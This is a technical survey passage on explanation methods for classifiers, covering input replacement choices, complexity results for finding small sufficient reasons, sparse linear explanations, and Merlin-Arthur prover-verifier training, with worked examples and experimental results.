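| Variables held at 1 | Marginal replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
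| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

For any δ above ½, the smallest δ-relevant set under marginal replacement is {x1}, which contains the only variable the classifier uses. Under conditional replacement, {x2} is equally good, because a completion conditioned on x2 = 1 sets x1 to 1. A search may therefore return {x2} and leave out x1.

Adding a third variable can turn this tie into a clear preference for the wrong answer. Let x1 and x2 be independent fair coins, let x3 always equal x1 AND x2, and let the classifier compute x1 AND x2 without reading x3. At (1, 1, 1) and δ = 0.9, the smallest set is {x1, x2} under marginal replacement but {x3} alone under conditional replacement.

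The example of two equal inputs comes from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, where Dominik Janzing and colleagues use it to criticise conditional Shapley values. At (1, 1), conditional replacement gives each input a Shapley value of ¼, while marginal replacement gives x1 the full ½ and x2 nothing.

Their argument is causal. They distinguish an object's properties in the world from the numbers entered into the algorithm. The properties may influence one another, but we can change one number without changing the others. To find the effect of setting some inputs, we should therefore use marginal replacement, drawing the rest from their usual joint distribution without conditioning on the values we set. This requires no knowledge of how the properties are related, only that the inputs determine the output.

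Janzing and colleagues support this with experiments on linear functions, where they take α_j(x_j − E[X_j]) as the true contribution of an input with coefficient α_j. Marginal Shapley values came closer to this value than conditional ones did. But for a linear function this formula is the marginal Shapley value, so the result was guaranteed apart from sampling error. The causal argument is much stronger evidence than these experiments.

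In their Frank-Wolfe paper, Macdonald and colleagues justify keeping Gaussian noise by citing Janzing and colleagues and Macdonald's 2020 workshop paper. They write that more data-adaptive replacements "can even be detrimental for uncovering the reasoning of a classifier". Janzing and colleagues support only part of this choice, because they defend marginal replacement but not Gaussian noise. For photographs, marginal replacement would mean pasting in the corresponding pixels of a randomly chosen real photograph. For a linear classifier, the two replacements give the same distortion if their means and covariances match, but a deep network can react to them very differently.

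Picard and colleagues describe a case closer to practice, in which a classifier recognises huskies only by the snow behind them. If we remove the snow, a good inpainter restores it from the rest of the picture. If we remove the dog, the inpainter fills the gap with more snow. The classifier's score hardly changes in either case, so the snow seems unimportant. The instrument results are ambiguous in the same way. A magnitude score of 0.0 for guitars may mean that the network does not use magnitude, or that the inpainter can predict the relevant part of it from the phase.

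Conditional replacement also has a more general limit. If it is exact, it runs the classifier only on inputs that can occur. When x1 always equals x2 in the data, the classifiers x1, x2 and x1 AND x2 give the same output on every such input, so they must receive identical explanations. Marginal replacement gives them different smallest sets, {x1}, {x2} and {x1, x2}, because it also tests inputs like (1, 0), which never occur.

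The dispute is mainly about whether the classifier's behaviour at (1, 0) matters. Someone who cares only about data like the training data can reasonably say it doesn't. But if the correlation might break, for instance when a husky appears on a beach, we need to know which variable the classifier uses. I think this concern is more important for checking a classifier, since hidden reliance on a background is one of the main things people hope to discover. However, it supports marginal replacement with real pixels, and pasting together two photographs also produces images unlike the training data.

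Some evidence suggests that inpainting helps in practice. Agarwal (2020), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, reports that generative models made existing attribution methods more accurate and reliable.

### Diffusion models and other recent replacements

Better image generators produce more natural completions, but they do not solve the husky problem, because a more accurate generator is better at restoring the withheld snow.

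*An AI-powered Bayesian Generative Modeling Approach for Arbitrary Conditional Inference* (2026) presents a single model, trained on 60,000 MNIST digits, that can sample the missing pixels for any pattern of gaps. This is the sampler that conditional RDE would need for digits. One test of the model's quality is whether a classifier becomes more accurate once the model has filled random 5 by 5 holes, so a good completion is one that restores the evidence for the right class.

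*Missing Data Imputation under Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) proves that the hidden variables behind its completions converge to the correct conditional distribution as the number of samples grows. The theorem assumes that all the learned models are exact, which nobody can check for photographs. An explanation based on such completions therefore depends on the generator as well as the classifier, and an error in the generator can look like a property of the classifier.

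Cohen and colleagues avoid part of the problem by choosing what the completion should show. They take the 10% to 50% of an image that a relevance map scores highest and use the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to repaint it as the classifier's second most likely class. The map does well if the prediction switches to that class. This test clearly separated real maps from random ones, which deletion and similar replacements often failed to do. For convolutional networks, it also ranked Grad-CAM or FullGrad first instead of SmoothGrad.

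Their ranking also agreed better with human preferences, though that is weak evidence about what a network uses. The test cannot be used when much more than half the image is repainted, because Stable Diffusion then often just adds a second object. RDE's sparse maps would require repainting 95% or more.

For medical images, a healthy version of the patient's image is a natural baseline. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) uses a diffusion model to generate one such version, or 50 varied ones, and computes Integrated Gradients from these baselines to the real image.

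Picard and colleagues instead make the replacement independent of the image. For each network, they optimise one picture that has the frequencies of natural images but makes every value entering the last layer zero, so the picture gives the network no evidence for any class. This removed information better than the usual replacements while staying closer to the training data. They also show why no single replacement can be neutral between attribution methods. In a linear model, setting input i to zero changes the output by w_i x_i, but adding noise between 0 and 1 changes it by w_i/2 on average. Zeroing therefore favours methods that rank inputs by slope times value, while adding noise favours methods that rank them by slope.

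### The question behind each replacement

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds another possibility, in which changing one property in the world may change others. For the two equal inputs, whether x2 matters then depends on which input causes the other. If x2 causes x1, setting x2 to 1 also sets x1 to 1, so x2 affects the output indirectly. If x1 causes x2, setting x2 has no effect on the output.

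The replacements are therefore not all rival estimates of one quantity:

| Replacement | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Do the kept inputs preserve the score when the rest is noise? |
| Values from a random real input | Which inputs does the classifier's computation use? |
| Completion that fits the kept inputs | How well do the kept inputs predict the output on realistic data? |
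| Causal model of the inputs | What would happen to the output if someone changed this property in the world? |
| Image with no evidence for any class | How much evidence does this network find in these pixels? |
| Repainting as another class, or as healthy | What would have to look different for a different result? |

A user can also test the same set of pixels with more than one kind of replacement. If the set preserves the prediction with realistic completions but not with pixels from random photographs, it may be a proxy for other inputs the classifier uses, as x2 was for x1. Conversely, a patch of fur might keep the label "dog" when the rest is noise, because noise never produces a cat, but lose it when half the realistic completions are cats.

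## Small relevant sets with a guarantee: restricted models, averages and sparse linear explanations

RDE and its later versions return a relevance map but do not guarantee that the selected variables are close to the smallest relevant set. Because of the hardness results, a method with a guarantee has to restrict or change the problem. Researchers have proved guarantees by explaining only simpler classifiers, averaging over inputs, replacing the set with a short linear formula, and training a new classifier whose decisions must come with evidence.

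### Why deleting variables one at a time fails

For sufficient reasons, one can release the fixed variables one at a time until releasing any more would break the guarantee. The resulting set is subset-minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside it is also a sufficient reason, although a smaller set that includes other variables may exist.

For δ < 1 the procedure can stop too early, because fixing a variable can lower the survival probability. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, give an example with three inputs, all equal to 1, and δ = 5/8. One such function outputs 0 only when exactly two of its inputs are 1. With all three inputs fixed, the prediction is certain to survive. Releasing any one of them lowers the probability to ½, so the procedure stops with three variables. But the empty set also qualifies, because the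 probability with nothing fixed is 5/8.

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets*, explain the problem by writing the survival probability as a fraction. The denominator counts the inputs that agree with x on the fixed variables, and the numerator counts those that also receive the same class. Releasing a variable can change both numbers, so the fraction can rise or fall. They propose instead limiting the joint probability that a random input agrees with x on S and receives a different class. Fixing more variables never raises this probability, so deletion works again. In the three-input example, it is 3/8 with nothing fixed, then 1/4, 1/8 and 0 as the inputs are fixed one by one.

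The joint probability is a weak substitute, though. With fair bits, a random input agrees with x on any ten variables with probability 1/1,024. Any ten variables therefore satisfy a joint limit of 0.001, even if inputs that agree with x on them almost always get a different prediction from x.

### Trees, naive Bayes and linear models

A decision tree tests one variable at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the class. With independent inputs, its survival probabilities are easy to compute by adding up the probabilities of the leaves with the right class, but searching for a small relevant set is still hard. Arenas and colleagues proved that, for any fixed δ, no polynomial-time algorithm finds the smallest δ-relevant set for every tree unless P = NP. Even a subset-minimal set is hard to find when δ is part of the problem instance, although deletion finds one quickly for δ = 1.

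In *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023), Kozachinskiy ruled out good approximations as well. It is NP-hard to distinguish a tree with a very small and very reliable set from a tree in which even a mildly reliable set needs almost all the variables. These results show that short explanations can be computationally hard to find even for decision trees, which many people regard as the standard example of an interpretable model.

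Arenas and colleagues also showed that the search takes polynomial time if, for every node, only a limited number of variables appear both below that node and elsewhere in the tree. They also found that a subset-minimal set is easy to find in a monotone tree, where changing a 0 to a 1 never turns a positive answer negative. For a positive prediction, fixing a variable at 1 never lowers the probability that the prediction holds, and fixing one at 0 never raises it. We can therefore release all the variables fixed at 0 first, then safely delete from those that remain.

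Another option is to accept the weaker result that deletion gives. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, call a set locally minimal if releasing any single variable breaks the guarantee. They find such sets in polynomial time for decision trees. They also cover naive Bayes classifiers, which add one term for the class and one for each variable's value, then choose the class with the highest total. The method can count completions with the same total together, so its running time depends on how many digits the terms have. In the three-input example, all three variables form a locally minimal set, although the empty set also satisfies the guarantee. In the paper's experiments, however, locally minimal sets were usually subset-minimal too.

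Linear models, which output 1 when the weighted sum w·x reaches a threshold t, allow a stronger guarantee. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an example in which a probabilistic explanation is much smaller than a sufficient reason. The model has 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, with a weight of 1,000 on the first, a weight of 1 on each of the others, and a threshold of 1,250. A sufficient reason needs the first input and 250 others. If only the first input is fixed and the other 999 are random, the prediction fails when fewer than 250 of them are 1. The expected number is about 500 with a standard deviation of about 16, so this practically never happens, and the probabilistic explanation needs only one input instead of 251.

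They give each variable the score

s_i = w_i (2x_i − 1)(2Φ(x) − 1),

which is positive if the variable's actual value supports the prediction and negative if it counts against it. With fair random bits as replacements, the k variables with the highest scores always form the best set of size k. The three-input circuit from the start is itself a linear model, because it outputs 1 exactly when x1 + x2 − 2x3 ≥ 0. At (1, 1, 1) the scores are 1, 1 and −2. Fixing the variables in that order gives survival probabilities of 5/8, 3/4, 1 and 1, which never fall, because the harmful variable comes last.

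The search is now trivial, but computing the exact survival probability is still hard, even for a linear model. The algorithm estimates it by sampling and draws the threshold δ* at random from the range δ − ε to δ + ε. A random threshold is unlikely to be too close to a candidate's survival probability for sampling to show which is larger. With probability at least 1 − γ, the algorithm returns the smallest set for δ*, in time roughly proportional to d/(ε²γ²). That set may not be the smallest for δ itself. Because δ* can fall below δ, a bank that must not overstate its explanation can aim slightly above δ.

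The guarantee also requires the random bits to be independent and to have the same probability of being 1. A linear model is a network without hidden layers, so it is much simpler than an image classifier.

Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, studied additive models, including neural additive models, which have a separate small network for each input and add up the networks' outputs. If each input has only a few possible values, the smallest sufficient reason can be found in polynomial time, because one can list every output of every small network. With continuous inputs, even checking a sufficient reason is hard. Exact counting of completions, which δ < 1 requires, is hard in both settings. Neural additive models have no hidden neurons that combine several inputs, so the result does not cover ordinary ReLU networks either.

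### Guarantees on average over inputs

We can keep an arbitrary classifier if we stop requiring a guarantee for every input. Blanc, Lange and Tan do this in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (2021) with a decision tree that imitates the classifier. The explanation of an input x is the set of variables on x's path through the tree.

Suppose the tree disagrees with the network on 0.5% of uniformly random inputs. If we draw a random input x and then a random z that reaches the same leaf, the tree gives both the same class. The network can therefore classify them differently only if the tree disagrees with it on x or on z, and each has probability 0.5%. So fixing the variables on the path preserves the network's prediction with probability at least 99% on average over x, and at most 10% of inputs can have a failure probability of 10% or more.

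The full tree may be too large to build, but explaining one input takes only one path. Blanc and colleagues learn that path without constructing the rest, so the amount of computation depends on the tree's depth instead of its size. They bound the path's length using a theorem by Smyth that relates the size of a function's sufficient reasons to the depth of its decision trees. The algorithm only needs to run the classifier, so their result applies to networks of any size. But the bound on the explanation's length depends on the size of the smallest set averaged over all inputs, not on its size for the input being explained, and the guarantee may not hold for an unusual input, such as an atypical loan application.

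Bassan and colleagues look for a single set of variables for all inputs. They call S a global δ-sufficient reason if its survival probability, averaged over all inputs x, is at least δ. A local δ-sufficient reason applies to a single x. As noted for the three-input circuit, fixing another variable can't lower the global average, so the global measure is monotone.

With independent inputs, the global measure is also supermodular, which means that a variable's gain never shrinks as the set it joins grows:

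v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≤ v(S' ∪ {i}) − v(S') whenever S is part of S' and i is in neither.

The table shows this for x2 on the circuit.

| Already fixed | Average survival probability | Gain from also fixing x2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 17/32 | 1/32 |
| x1 | 9/16 | 1/16 |
| x3 | 13/16 | 1/16 |
| x1 and x3 | 7/8 | 1/8 |

Both properties follow from splitting the average into nonnegative amounts, one for each group of variables. The average with S fixed is the sum of the amounts for all groups that lie inside S. On the circuit, the empty group contributes 17/32, x3 alone contributes 9/32, and each of the other six groups contributes 1/32. Adding a variable to S can't remove an amount, and a larger set completes more groups.

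Monotonicity makes deletion reliable again. The procedure starts with all variables and repeatedly releases the one that lowers the average least, until every further release would push it below δ. (The published pseudocode stops as soon as any release would do so, which can be too early.) The theorems of Bassan and colleagues contrast this with explanations of one prediction:

| Goal | Classifier and distribution | One set for all inputs | One prediction |
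|---|---|---|---|
| Subset-minimal set | Decision tree, independent inputs | Polynomial time | Not in polynomial time unless P = NP |
| Subset-minimal set | Neural network or tree ensemble, finite dataset | Polynomial time | Not in polynomial time unless P = NP |
| Nearly smallest set | Neural network or tree ensemble, finite dataset, independent inputs | Within a constant factor | No bounded factor in polynomial time unless P = NP |

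To find a nearly smallest set, the algorithm starts with the empty set and repeatedly adds the variable that raises the average most. With two classes, its approximation factor depends mainly on the largest ratio of the gain from fixing a variable last to the gain from fixing it first. On the circuit, this ratio is 4, for x1 and x2. For an XOR of two inputs, it is infinite because fixing one input alone gains nothing, so the theorem gives no bound.

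They also study the opposite task of finding a small set of variables whose randomisation changes the prediction with probability at least δ on average. The gain from adding a variable shrinks as the set grows, and the approximation factor is at most of order ln |D|, where |D| is the number of rows in the dataset.

The constant-factor results assume a finite dataset and independent inputs, which are hard to satisfy together. If d bits vary and are exactly independent, every combination of values must appear, so the dataset needs at least 2^d rows, or over a million for 20 bits. Real tables have correlated columns, so these two theorems are of little use for them.

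Finding a subset-minimal set does not require independence. The network runs only once on each row and the rest is counting, so the network's size has little effect on the running time. For 784 pixels, deletion examines at most 307,720 candidate sets. However, the replacements come only from rows that agree with x on S. If a handful of pixels distinguishes every picture in the dataset, fixing them leaves only the original picture, and the average is exactly 1, whichever pixels the network uses. The method makes more sense for a table with a few repeated values per column. A fixed set of pixel positions is also a poor explanation for photographs, because an object such as a dog is not always in the same place.

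### Sparse linear explanations

Koriche and colleagues explain individual predictions of arbitrary networks with a linear function instead of a relevant set. Each input bit is −1 or +1. An explanation is a list of weights w, at most k of them nonzero, that reproduces the prediction at x exactly, so that w·x = Φ(x), a condition they call anchoring. In one of their examples, a bank charges an applicant 8% interest. The explanation attributes −3 points to a low debt ratio and +11 to a short credit history, amounts that a set of the two variables would not show.

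The relevance error of w is the expected value of ¼(Φ(z) − Φ(x))² over random inputs z with w·z = w·x. For a classifier with outputs −1 and +1, this is the probability that the prediction changes. If no combination of the nonzero weights cancels out, w·z = w·x holds only when z agrees with x on the variables with nonzero weight, so w describes an ordinary relevant set. Minimising the relevance error is still NP^PP-hard for neural networks.

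They therefore minimise the fidelity error, the expected value of ¼(w·z − Φ(z))² over random inputs z in a neighbourhood of x. This is a standard regression error, and they can estimate it by sampling. Each bit of z independently keeps its value from x with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), so a larger σ keeps z closer to x.

Anchoring connects the two errors. Whenever w·z = w·x, the linear function outputs Φ(x) at z, so its error there is exactly the change in the network's output. The relevance error is thus the average fidelity loss over these inputs alone, which is at most the total fidelity error divided by their probability. They include every z that agrees with x on the k variables in use, so their probability is at least (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k). Hence

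relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error.

With k = 5, the factor is 32 at σ = 0, where each bit flips half the time. It falls to 4.8 at σ = 1, about 1.9 at σ = 2 and 1.1 at σ = 4. But a larger σ also concentrates the samples around x. At σ = 4 a bit flips with probability 1.8%, so with 20 inputs about 70% of the samples are identical to x. The prediction would then stay the same at least 70% of the time even with no inputs fixed.

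Koriche and colleagues use two algorithms for the regression problem, an exact solver and iterative hard thresholding. The second alternates a gradient step with a move to the nearest anchored list of k weights. It runs in polynomial time, but its proven bound on fidelity error can be almost 1,000 times the optimum for k = 5 and σ = 2. In practice, its average errors were at most 6% above the solver's.

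They tested both on 16 datasets, with between 12 and 1,652 Boolean inputs, and explained ten predictions for each. The classification networks had one hidden layer of 100 neurons, and the regression networks had three, with 150, 100 and 50 neurons. The comparison included LIME and MAPLE, which uses a random forest to select the samples that count as neighbours of x. MAPLE did not keep to the limit of five weights and used almost 600 on average for the largest dataset. LIME kept to the limit but failed to meet the anchoring condition in all 160 cases.

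The relevance errors below are for k = 5, σ = 1 and 5,000 samples. The last row is a regression task.

| Dataset | Boolean inputs | Exact solver | Iterative method | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 17 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.043 |
| Nomao | 149 | 0.225 | 0.228 | 0.405 |
| Musk | 644 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.133 |
| Cancer drug response | 1,652 | 0.038 | 0.039 | 0.047 |

LIME had a higher relevance error than the solver on 15 of the 16 tables and tied on the other. It often had a lower fidelity error because it could ignore the anchoring condition. On the four tables tested with different sample sizes, more data did not help LIME, and both new methods did better with 100 samples than LIME did with 100,000.

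These results are good evidence for the algorithms, but the proven bound contributes little to them. On the classification tables, the average fidelity error was between about 0.11 and 0.23. Multiplying it by 4.8 gives an upper bound of at least 0.5 on the probability that the prediction changes, and for Nomao the bound exceeds 1. The measured probability for Credit Approval was below 0.01. Sampling can measure the relevance error of a finished explanation directly, so the bound is more useful as a reason to guide the search by fidelity than as a guarantee. The bound is more informative for regression, where the fidelity errors were mostly around 0.02 or less.

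The largest regression network had about 268,000 weights. The iterative method took at most 0.14 seconds per explanation on a graphics card, even with 1,652 inputs. Within its two-minute limit, the solver proved its answer optimal for every table with up to 69 inputs, but almost never for tables with 149 or more. A photograph with 150,528 input values would be a much larger problem, and its pixels are not independent bits.

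### Training the classifier with a prover and an adversary

Merlin-Arthur classifiers are named after a protocol in complexity theory in which a verifier checks evidence from an untrusted prover. In the version by Wäldchen and colleagues, the verifier is a classifier called Arthur that receives only a few selected pixels. The selector is either Merlin, which is helpful, or Morgana, which is misleading; both were mentioned earlier with the Frank-Wolfe solver. Arthur is not told which one chose the pixels and may answer "don't know".

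The adversary, Morgana, prevents Merlin and Arthur from cheating with a code. Suppose sea and sky appear equally often in pictures of boats and of islands. Merlin could select sea for every boat and sky for every island, and Arthur would learn this code and classify perfectly from uninformative pixels. Morgana breaks the code by selecting the sky in a picture of a boat, which Arthur then classifies as an island. To avoid such mistakes, Arthur has to stop relying on sea and sky, and Merlin has to select pixels that distinguish the classes.

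The guarantee concerns precision, the probability that another picture containing the selected pixels belongs to the same class. Let ε_c be Arthur's highest failure rate in either class with Merlin's pixels, and ε_s the highest rate at which Morgana tricks it into the wrong class. Both are measurable on test data. For two classes, Wäldchen and colleagues prove that the average precision is at least

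1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB)).

B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. The relative success rate α compares how often Morgana finds Merlin's convincing pixels in pictures of the other class that contain them with how often Merlin finds them. If both error rates are 5% and the other three numbers are 1, the precision is at least 90%. If κ is 10 instead, the bound falls to about 60%.

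The main weakness is κ, the asymmetric feature correlation, which measures how far a group of features can be concentrated in a few pictures of one class while being spread over many pictures of the other. In one example, six pictures in the first class each show a different fish, and a single picture in the second class shows all six. The same holds for six fruits with the classes reversed. Each fish appears once in each class, so seeing it gives no information about the class and the precision is ½. But Merlin and Arthur can use "fish" as a code for the first class, and Morgana can exploit this only in the one second-class picture out of seven that shows all the fish. Both error rates are 1/7. The formula would give a false bound of 0.71 with κ = 1, but it gives 0.36 with the correct value of 6.

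Nobody knows how to measure κ for a realistic dataset, and it can grow exponentially with the number of pixels. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that it is small, and conjecture that Merlin would struggle to find the features that make it large. The assumption about α is easier to defend if Morgana's algorithm is at least as powerful as Merlin's. For small tables, Morgana can try every option, such as all 3,432 ways to choose seven of 14 columns.

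They tested the bound on MNIST with two digits at a time, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. The measured precision was always above the bound. The bound was close to the measured precision when Merlin could select many pixels, but much too low for very small selections, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the classes. In one example, all 13 images that shared the pixels selected for a 4 were fours.

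Another experiment tested whether the method can expose a hidden bias. The researchers trained a classifier on census data to accept only men, allowed Merlin to reveal one column, and penalised it for revealing sex. When training ignored Morgana, Merlin used a code, revealing education for men and working hours for women. When training required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin revealed sex despite the penalty. A higher penalty made Merlin hide sex again, but accuracy then fell to 45%, so the classifier no longer discriminated. The experiment worked only after the researchers removed the columns for marital status and relationship, which are so closely correlated with sex that Merlin could use them instead.

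Unlike RDE, this method needs no replacement values, because precision is defined only over real pictures that contain the selected pixels. However, it requires training a new classifier, and the guarantee does not apply to an existing network. The theorem covers two classes, and the tests so far use pairs of handwritten digits and a census table with about a dozen columns.
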